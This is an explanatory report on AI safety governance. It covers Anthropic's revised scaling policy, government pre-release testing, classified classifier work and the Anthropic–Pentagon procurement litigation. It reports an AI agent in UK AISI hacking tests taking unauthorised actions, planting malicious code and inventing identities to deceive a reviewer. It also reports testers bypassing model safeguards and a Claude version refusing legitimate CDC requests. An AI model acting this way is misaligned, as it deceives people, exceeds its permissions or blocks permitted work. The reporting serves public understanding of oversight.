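Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted mainly of if-then promises. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before going further. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, said that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if a model's abilities advanced faster than the safeguards. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which omits the promise to pause.

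The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing the model weights is now only a recommendation for the industry. In exchange, Anthropic promised a public list of safety goals that it calls nonbinding. It also promised a Risk Report every three to six months that explains how dangerous it believes its models are and why it went ahead with them.

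Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Government action on safety had been slow, and politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also doubted that a single company could build the strongest safeguards, citing a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

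Competition was behind much of this. Anthropic argued in the policy that if it paused while others carried on, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a real problem, but any developer can make the same argument about any burdensome promise, and if every company waits for the others to tighten their safeguards first, none will.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, two researchers at the governance institute GovAI, were hostile to the change at first but came round to it. They concluded that admitting a constraint was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep, and they liked the Risk Reports. They also pointed out that, from the old policy's second version, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.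 The promise to pause had therefore been conditional for some time, though many readers took it as binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now see no value in any AI company's safety promises. Given the footnote, "broke" is probably too strong for what the policy literally said. But critics can fairly complain that Anthropic had earned trust with a promise that sounded firmer than it was.

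The rewrite is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise at Seoul to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. Under the preamble to the Seoul text, however, signatories may change their approach if they publicly explain why, and Anthropic did so at length. A company can apparently give up even the strongest promise in the text by publishing such an explanation.

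SB 53 may not have been much of an obstacle either. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, which Stelling and colleagues judged less comprehensive than the Responsible Scaling Policy. A company that keeps its legal duties and its larger ambitions in separate documents can revise the ambitions without changing what the law enforces.

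Anthropic has amended the policy three times since. In April 2026 it added a statement that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, though no one had disputed this. A more useful change later that month addressed Williams and Freund's objection that Anthropic would be assessing itself, since the policy required outside review of the Risk Reports only in rare cases. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request such a review and must approve the reviewers the company selects.

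## Government testing agreements and classified partnerships

Governments can check whether a model gives away the design of a nuclear weapon, but private reviewers cannot, because the law bars them from knowing the answer. Governments have also built teams to test models for less secret dangers, such as help with hacking. The two main teams are CAISI, in the US Commerce Department, and UK AISI. Neither can force developers to hand over a model, so both rely on agreements with them.

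### What the agreements provide

The American agreements date from 29 August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. The institute would get access to major new models before and after their release, study their risks with the developers, and suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* by NIST, the federal standards agency that houses CAISI. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

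Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, and CAISI renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The texts of the agreements are mostly unpublished, so outsiders know the terms mainly from such announcements.

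Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of helping with one, and anyone who stole its weights or bypassed its safeguards could use that capability. Testers therefore need to measure separately how much harm the model could do without safeguards and how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

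The developer receives the findings and decides how to respond. The findings also inform the government, because evaluators from other agencies may join the tests and CAISI convenes a task force of national security experts from across the government. UK AISI has a similar role. It has described its tests as early warnings, not certificates of safety, and it is not a regulator, as the trade association techUK (2024) explained. Neither body has the power to stop a release.

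### What the testers found

OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of this work on the same day in September 2025. The most serious finding in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) concerned ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. CAISI found two flaws that a skilled attacker could have used to take over a session and impersonate the user on other sites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

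UK AISI spent that summer attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others to retrain its filters or change how it enforced its rules. By the end, UK AISI considered the protections much stronger. It could still beat the whole system, but only with sophisticated methods that set off many alarms along the way. (OpenAI had switched off its account bans for the testers, so a real attacker would probably have lost access first.)

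The government testers also got past Anthropic's filters for harmful requests, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses but redesigned one safeguard because a patch would have left similar weaknesses open.

These are real improvements, but the companies wrote the accounts themselves. CAISI's own statement, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), is a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. Neither company listed every finding, gave the share it had fixed, or mentioned postponing a release because of the findings. Repairing a flaw may take a day of engineers' time, whereas a delay can cost millions. The accounts are good evidence that developers make inexpensive repairs when government testers ask,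 but they provide no evidence about whether developers would make expensive changes.

In tests of hacking ability in 2026, UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the reviewer, who rejected the code. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, adds that UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developer's safeguards, so the runs did not resemble ordinary use. Anthropic acknowledged failures in its security controls and the model's behaviour. It paused some outside hacking tests and tightened its containment and monitoring.

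### How testers lose access and independence

Access under a voluntary agreement lasts only as long as the developer wants it to. In 2024, three of the four leading developers had reportedly failed to give UK AISI the early access they had agreed to (Computer Weekly, *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*). In September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it beforehand, the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

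Later that month it emerged that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a senior official explained the request by saying that these were "American companies" and that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models.

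That is a serious reason, since a model good at finding flaws in software will find them in government software too. But Britain also has systems to protect, and testing after the launch comes too late to improve the safeguards for the first users. The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet UK AISI had tested Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also restricted to selected American organisations. Either American testers had finished with Mythos 5 first, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

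Anthropic appears to have complied with the White House's request. UK AISI could not penalise the company, whereas the US government had restricted exports of Anthropic's models only three months earlier. The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The public learned of both the request and its withdrawal from newspapers.

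In June 2026 officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented a new executive order on model review (Tillipman, *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, 2026). It was still not publishing in November, when ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that it had no permanent head. One director had lasted only days in April, and the next had resigned after a few months. The administration had meanwhile renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

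Officials had also asked the centre's staff to report informally to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the Commerce secretary had invited two White House officials in about April to help manage the centre, and three of its senior staff were to move to the White House and report to them. One of the two officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office made the request about UK AISI. Cairncross could therefore influence both the American tests and who else was allowed to test.

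Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre attention and money. CAISI is short of money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute, which puts its own budget at £66 million and has more than 100 technical staff. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, doubted that CAISI could keep up, citing a recent three-month period in which developers released six models.

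The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has kept publishing its test results. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) reports on the hacking abilities of OpenAI's newest model with the safeguards disabled. AISI may currently be the best source for American readers who want a government's assessment of an American model.

### Security clearances

The 2026 agreements with CAISI allow for testing in classified settings, where only people with a security clearance can take part. In the United States, a person can get a clearance only if an employer that does classified work sponsors them. Investigators then look into the person's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record, and officials weigh the results against published guidelines. Most agencies use the levels Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, while the Department of Energy, which is responsible for nuclear secrets,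 has its own, called L and Q. Even people with a clearance may see only the information their job requires. Foreign citizens are generally ineligible, which rules out many researchers at AI companies.

A company that handles classified information also needs a clearance. An agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and the government checks whether foreigners own or could control it. The company's most senior manager and its security officer need personal clearances. Other directors don't need clearances if the board formally resolves to keep classified material from them, so some directors can be barred from asking about the company's classified work.

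The agency that granted a clearance can suspend or withdraw it. The holder usually gets written reasons and can appeal within the executive branch, but since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) courts have seldom been willing to review the agency's judgement. Presidents can also intervene. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. The order also suspended clearances held by staff at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs then worked. Krebs resigned within days. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten employees had clearances and that it expected no material harm. A company that depended on classified contracts would have had far more to lose, and officials would not need to mention that risk to influence it.

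Clearances also divide a company's staff. Suppose twelve of 4,000 employees are cleared to see how a new model did on a classified weapons test. If they advise against releasing it, they can't explain why to the engineers who would have to fix it. If they report that all is well, their colleagues can't check the test for mistakes, and directors without clearances have to rely on a summary when they vote. Outside researchers may not know the test took place. An employee who thinks managers have misrepresented the result can go to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, but may face prosecution for telling a journalist. The need for directors who can see such results gives a company another reason to want someone like Nakasone on its safety committee, since a former head of the NSA can probably get a clearance more easily than most directors.

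### The nuclear classifier

The case for testing AI models in secret is strongest when the tests concern nuclear weapons. American law treats information about the design of these weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out. A developer testing its model without government help would struggle to recognise a dangerous answer, and could break the law by compiling a list of correct answers.

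Anthropic partnered with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains America's nuclear weapons. The two had also worked for over a year on using Claude safely in top-secret settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Starting in April 2024, NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic's team.

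Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. To test it, the company generated artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*) from examples the NNSA supplied. It ran the classifier on these prompts and sent the results to the agency, which checked them against the correct labels. The two sides then refined the classifier and repeated the process. Because the prompts were artificial, the NNSA did not have to reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not have to hand over its users' conversations.

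The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Its only errors were therefore the 5.2% of dangerous prompts it missed, which made up 3.8% of the whole test. So about 73% of the prompts were dangerous (3.8 divided by 5.2). In a test of 300, that would be roughly 219 dangerous prompts, of which the classifier missed 11, and only 81 harmless ones.

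Finding no false alarms in 81 harmless conversations is weak evidence that a classifier never raises them. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would make no errors on a sample of 81 about one time in twelve. A 3% error rate matters because nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about nuclear topics is harmless. If 100,000 people ask and ten of them want a weapon, that rate produces about 3,000 mistaken flags alongside nine or ten correct ones.

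Anthropic got false alarms when it tried the classifier on some real traffic. The classifier flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons prompted by news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running. Anthropic has not published a false-alarm rate for real use.

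The classifier and its test both came from the NNSA's guidance, so the test measures how well the classifier reproduces the agency's judgement. If the agency left a warning sign off its list, the classifier could miss it and still score well. Only someone with nuclear knowledge and a clearance could find such a gap. Publishing the list would let more people look for gaps, but it would also tell a would-be bomb-maker which phrases to avoid.

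Secrecy about test questions is common for less dangerous subjects too. UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, said it kept its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the results. Tillipman accepts secrecy for test questions, but not for the standard a model has to meet or the means of challenging a decision. She was writing about the classified benchmark that decides which models qualify for US pre-release review, but her remedy would also suit the nuclear classifier. She proposes that the government publish a common method, put the secret details in a restricted annex, and accredit outside assessors to run the tests. A laboratory with security clearance that had no part in writing the NNSA's list could test the classifier on prompts the laboratory wrote itself and publish only the score. Outsiders would have to trust the laboratory, but would no longer have to rely on the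 agency and the company that built the classifier.

### The telephone companies and the NSA

American telephone companies entered a much larger secret partnership with the government after the attacks of September 2001. They handed over their customers' communications, which no AI testing agreement is known to involve. Their case is still the most fully documented example of what happens when a company relies on secret assurances that its help is legal.

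In October 2001 President Bush authorised the NSA to collect phone calls, emails and records of who had contacted whom without the court orders that a 1978 surveillance law normally required. The agency needed telecommunications companies' help because their cables carried the traffic. The companies received regularly renewed letters stating that the president had authorised the programme and that the attorney general considered it lawful. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found one exception, a letter covering less than sixty days that cited the White House counsel instead of the attorney general. The Justice Department had refused in March 2004 to approve the programme in its existing form, but the programme continued for a time.

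Qwest, a phone company in the western states, refused to hand over call records without legal process, according to a lawyer for its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio. While fighting insider trading charges, Nacchio later alleged that the government had punished Qwest by denying it contracts. A jury convicted him, and no court ever confirmed his claim about the contracts.

Few people inside the companies knew about the programme. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician in San Francisco, learned that equipment in his building was sending copies of internet traffic to a locked room. By his account, ordinary technicians could not enter the room, and the NSA had interviewed the one colleague who could. Klein worked out the room's purpose from wiring documents, and after retiring he took them to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

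The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005, and the foundation sued AT&T the following month in *Hepting v. AT&T*. About forty lawsuits against telephone companies followed. The government asked the court to dismiss *Hepting*, arguing that a trial would expose state secrets, but the judge, Vaughn Walker, refused in July 2006. He wrote that no reasonable company could have believed the alleged mass surveillance was legal. One of the laws at issue set minimum damages of $1,000 for each customer whose records a company had unlawfully disclosed, so a company that lost a case covering ten million customers could have owed $10 billion.

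In July 2008 Congress gave the companies retroactive immunity. Under the FISA Amendments Act, a court had to dismiss a lawsuit if the attorney general certified that the company had not helped, or that it had acted on a written request describing the programme as authorised and lawful. The judge could check, partly in secret, whether substantial evidence supported the certificate, but could not consider whether the programme had been lawful. Judge Walker dismissed the cases in 2009. An appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012.

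The Senate committee had argued that the companies acted in good faith in an emergency, could not defend themselves without revealing secrets, and would hesitate to help next time if Congress did not protect them. Opponents answered that the law already protected any company with a court order or a proper certificate from the attorney general, so a company needed the new immunity only if it had neither. The committee was right that a company bound to secrecy could not show a court which of these documents it had. But Congress could have dealt with that by making the government the defendant instead, and the Senate voted down an amendment to do so.

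Because Congress granted immunity, a company that receives a similar request can hope that Congress will remove its liability afterwards if it helps, and it still has to worry about its government contracts if it refuses. The customers lost their claims against the companies and had to pursue the government instead. AT&T customers filed *Jewel v. NSA* in 2008, but the courts never decided whether the surveillance had been lawful, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

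## Government contracts as leverage over AI companies

Joseph Nacchio never proved that Qwest lost government contracts because it refused to help the NSA. In February 2026, by contrast, the president and the defence secretary announced on social media the consequences Anthropic would face for refusing the government. The dispute that followed is the best-documented case of a government using its purchases to steer an AI company.

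A government can write its demands into a contract with an AI company, or threaten to buy elsewhere if the company refuses them. It can also tell its other suppliers to stop dealing with the company, which puts far more of the company's revenue at risk than the government's own spending with it.

### Demands written into contracts

Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed in July 2025, directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful and admit uncertainty. They must also be neutral, meaning developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order's main example of ideological bias is diversity, equity and inclusion. It acknowledges that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI works in the private market, and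 presents the rule as a customer's choice about what to buy.

The order requires each new contract to include the principles, and a vendor that breaks them and fails to fix the problem can be made to pay for its model's removal. The White House budget office's guidance of December 2025 lets vendors show compliance largely through documents, such as usage policies and model descriptions, so the burden is light so far. But no vendor can be sure what an official will regard as ideological, so a cautious one will avoid anything that might qualify. If it sells the same model to everyone, this caution will also affect what its other customers get.

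In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing terms for much of the government, proposed a standard clause for AI contracts. It would give the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for any lawful purpose and prohibit refusals based on the vendor's own policies. The clause would override the vendor's usual terms and make contractors responsible for the developers whose models they resell. A developer with no government contract of its own would therefore have to accept the terms or lose those resellers as customers.

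Both texts are public and apply to every vendor, so a company can object to them, account for them in its price or decline to bid. The Pentagon's main demand of Anthropic was also public. In a memo of 9 January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Anthropic could not have learned from the memo what the penalty for refusing would be.

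### Two restrictions and a deadline

Rita Lin, the federal district judge in San Francisco who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, set out the history of the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 they signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

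In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted all usage restrictions removed. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which concerned surveillance and lethal weapons without human control. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

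The Pentagon answered that elected leaders and the officers under them decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could call it in real time to request an exception. A commander has good reason to dislike that idea during an operation. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, that a company may decline the government's business, but a vendor the military depends on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

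Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable and said that other vendors had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that shuts a company out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, because they treated Claude as both too dangerous to use and too valuable to do without.

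Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

### How the penalty spread to other companies

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

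This greatly increased what Anthropic stood to lose. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A 10% chance of losing $2 billion, for example, has the same expected cost as the certain loss of a $200 million agreement. Anthropic made the estimate while in litigation, but its customers were plainly worried. More than a hundred business customers contacted it about the measures, and one partner switched to a competing model for work on a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence.

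The official reasons were written after the announcement. Michael completed a four-page memo on the risk one business day later, on Monday 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company had become more dangerous as it grew "increasingly hostile" in the press. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the draft contract.

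### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. OpenAI then published parts of the contract, which allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The first version's surveillance terms mainly listed existing laws that the Pentagon would follow. After public criticism, the two sides added an explicit ban on intentional surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers.

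OpenAI said these terms protected the same principles that Anthropic was defending. The weapons terms are weaker, however, because the limit applies only where another rule already requires human control, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate" human judgment without banning such weapons. OpenAI says the contract locks in the rules in force when it signed, so the Pentagon could not escape the limit by loosening its directive. The amended surveillance terms are stronger, because American law has generally let agencies buy data that they would need a warrant to demand. Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, but he was writing about a rival on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer, and before the contract was amended.

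The Pentagon's choice is hard to explain as a worry about suppliers interfering during an operation, because OpenAI's arrangement offers more opportunity for that than Anthropic's. OpenAI's models run in the cloud behind safety filters that the company operates, and its own staff stay involved. Anthropic supplies a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, and then cannot see how officials use it and cannot change it or switch it off. The Pentagon probably cared about who decides which uses are acceptable. OpenAI tied most of its limits to law and government policy, while Anthropic based its limits on its own judgement of what Claude should do.

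### Two lawsuits under two laws

Hegseth had based the designation on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. On 9 March it sued in the federal district court in San Francisco over Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the older statute. The same day it petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive jurisdiction over designations under the newer statute.

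Judge Lin acted first, issuing a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked all three measures before her while the case continued. If the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). Michael called the decision a disgrace with dozens of factual errors. The Pentagon's technology chief said the ban stood regardless (The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*). The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency order to suspend the injunction.

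On 8 April three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the parallel designation while they considered whether it was lawful, but they agreed to hear the case quickly. They compared the harm each side might suffer in the meantime, weighing the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war against "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", in a passage quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

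Lin's injunction freed Anthropic from the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott, while the D.C. Circuit's order kept Claude out of defence contracts. Meanwhile, other parts of the government were seeking Anthropic's help. In April, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on the company's new Mythos model, and news reports said that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

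### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, made her injunction permanent. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair procedure and misused the supply-chain statute.

For the speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without it. Lin found the motive in the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had counted its conduct in the press as part of the risk in his memo. She also noted that there was no record of a supply-chain problem with Anthropic from before the dispute became public.

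The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. This is its best argument, and the ultimatum supports it, since Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the designation for rejecting a contract term and did not demand that Amodei stop giving interviews. But he made the threat after weeks of press coverage, and the government later weakened its own case by telling the court that Anthropic might secretly alter future models whatever its contract allowed. Lin reasoned that, if so, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the supposed danger, so the refusal cannot fully explain the designation.

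Part of the dispute is whether refusing to sign counts as speech. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), a law professor's post on Dorf on Law, argued that it does not, but that Anthropic could still win on retaliation. Lin took a broader view of what counted as speech, since Anthropic had been explaining its limits publicly and to officials for months. The government also argued that it had more freedom to react to a contractor's speech as a buyer than as a regulator. Lin answered that a buyer may end a contract but may not tell thousands of private firms to boycott a company. She added that Anthropic would win even under the more lenient test for buyers.

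Lin's other findings do not depend on motive. The statute, section 3252 of title 10, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The statute also requires the secretary to determine that no milder measure would work and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth asserted that none would work, but the record contained no discussion of any. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but this assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

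Giving Anthropic a chance to respond might have changed the result. Michael's memo relied on the idea that Anthropic could access a model after deployment, which the company showed was false. The government then dropped that claim and argued that a future version might arrive "poisoned". Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it, and that any AI supplier could attempt the same thing. At a hearing in July, government lawyers had argued that models are too large and opaque to inspect like ordinary hardware, which is a fair point but applies equally to OpenAI's models.

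Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, partly because the company had barely argued it. She also ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority to order the boycott.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

On 3 September the Pentagon said that the designation still stood. That was correct for the half that Lin had no power to review, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that half by two votes to one on 25 September.

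The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read the last phrase in its broadest sense. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that, on his reasoning, to manipulate something can mean to control it skilfully, and to deny can mean to decline to allow. On that reading, the definition covers a supplier that controls what its model will do and so declines to allow some military uses, even if its reasons are honest.

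The majority also thought that courts owe the Pentagon more deference when it judges threats to national security. It accepted Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to a Reuters report in Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The fear has some basis, since a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the Pentagon uses a separate version. But the two restrictions in dispute existed only in the contract, and Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, so they could not make a model shut down.

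Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at deceptive, hostile acts, not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary although the law's legislative history supports the opposite reading. Henderson's reading seems better, although the words "any person" give the majority some support. Software licences commonly restrict what the customer may do, so on the majority's reading a great many suppliers could count as supply-chain risks.

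| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Do open contract limits count? | No | Yes |
| Also under review | Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott | Nothing further |
| Was it retaliation? | Yes | No |
| Effect | Measures blocked | Claude excluded from Pentagon systems |

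The different statutes explain only part of the split. Lin alone considered the most openly punitive measures, Trump's ban and the boycott, which made retaliation easier to see in her case. But both courts considered Hegseth's decision of 3 March, and they disagreed on whether he made it to punish criticism. They also disagreed on whether Anthropic was entitled to a hearing first. Lin saw no emergency that could justify skipping one, while the D.C. Circuit rejected the company's due process claim along with its other claims.

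Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a thin basis for a prediction. The November summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing and mentions no settlement.

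The San Francisco case may not be over either. The two sides had put the government's appeal against the March injunction on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. When Lin issued her final ruling in August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal that ruling too.

### What the government may still do

Under Lin's ruling, the government may not punish Anthropic for criticising it. Agencies may not carry out Trump's ban, and the Pentagon may not enforce the boycott or the designation under the older statute. The ruling does not require anyone to buy Claude. Lin wrote that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers and end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

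An agency may therefore lawfully reject Claude because it wants a model without usage limits, but not because Amodei gave an interview. In practice, it may be hard to tell which reason the agency acted on. An official who has read the ruling can leave the interview out of the file and write only that another model suited the agency better. Anthropic won largely because Trump and Hegseth gave their reasons on social media, and a more discreet administration would have left much less evidence.

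The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the Pentagon much more leverage over AI companies. Unless the full court changes the result, Claude remains barred from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work on them. The ruling also makes the threat of exclusion more credible to the next company, because a court has now upheld it against an American supplier with no hostile intent. CCIA, a trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, regards the ruling as a potentially coercive procurement tool.

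### What happened to the safeguards

According to the court record, Anthropic gave up safeguards for the Pentagon before anyone threatened it. By January 2026, its terms for defence users permitted offensive hacking, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. Anthropic offered to drop most of the remaining limits during the talks about GenAI.mil, when the Pentagon was pressing it only as a customer. It kept the last two despite the threats in February. Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so nobody outside the government can say whether officials observed those two limits while they had the model.

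Anthropic dropped the promise to pause training from its Responsible Scaling Policy on the same day that Hegseth met Amodei. Neither the company's published reasons nor Lin's account of the negotiations connects the two events, although the timing looks suspicious. The policy deals with catastrophic risks, not the terms on which soldiers may use Claude.

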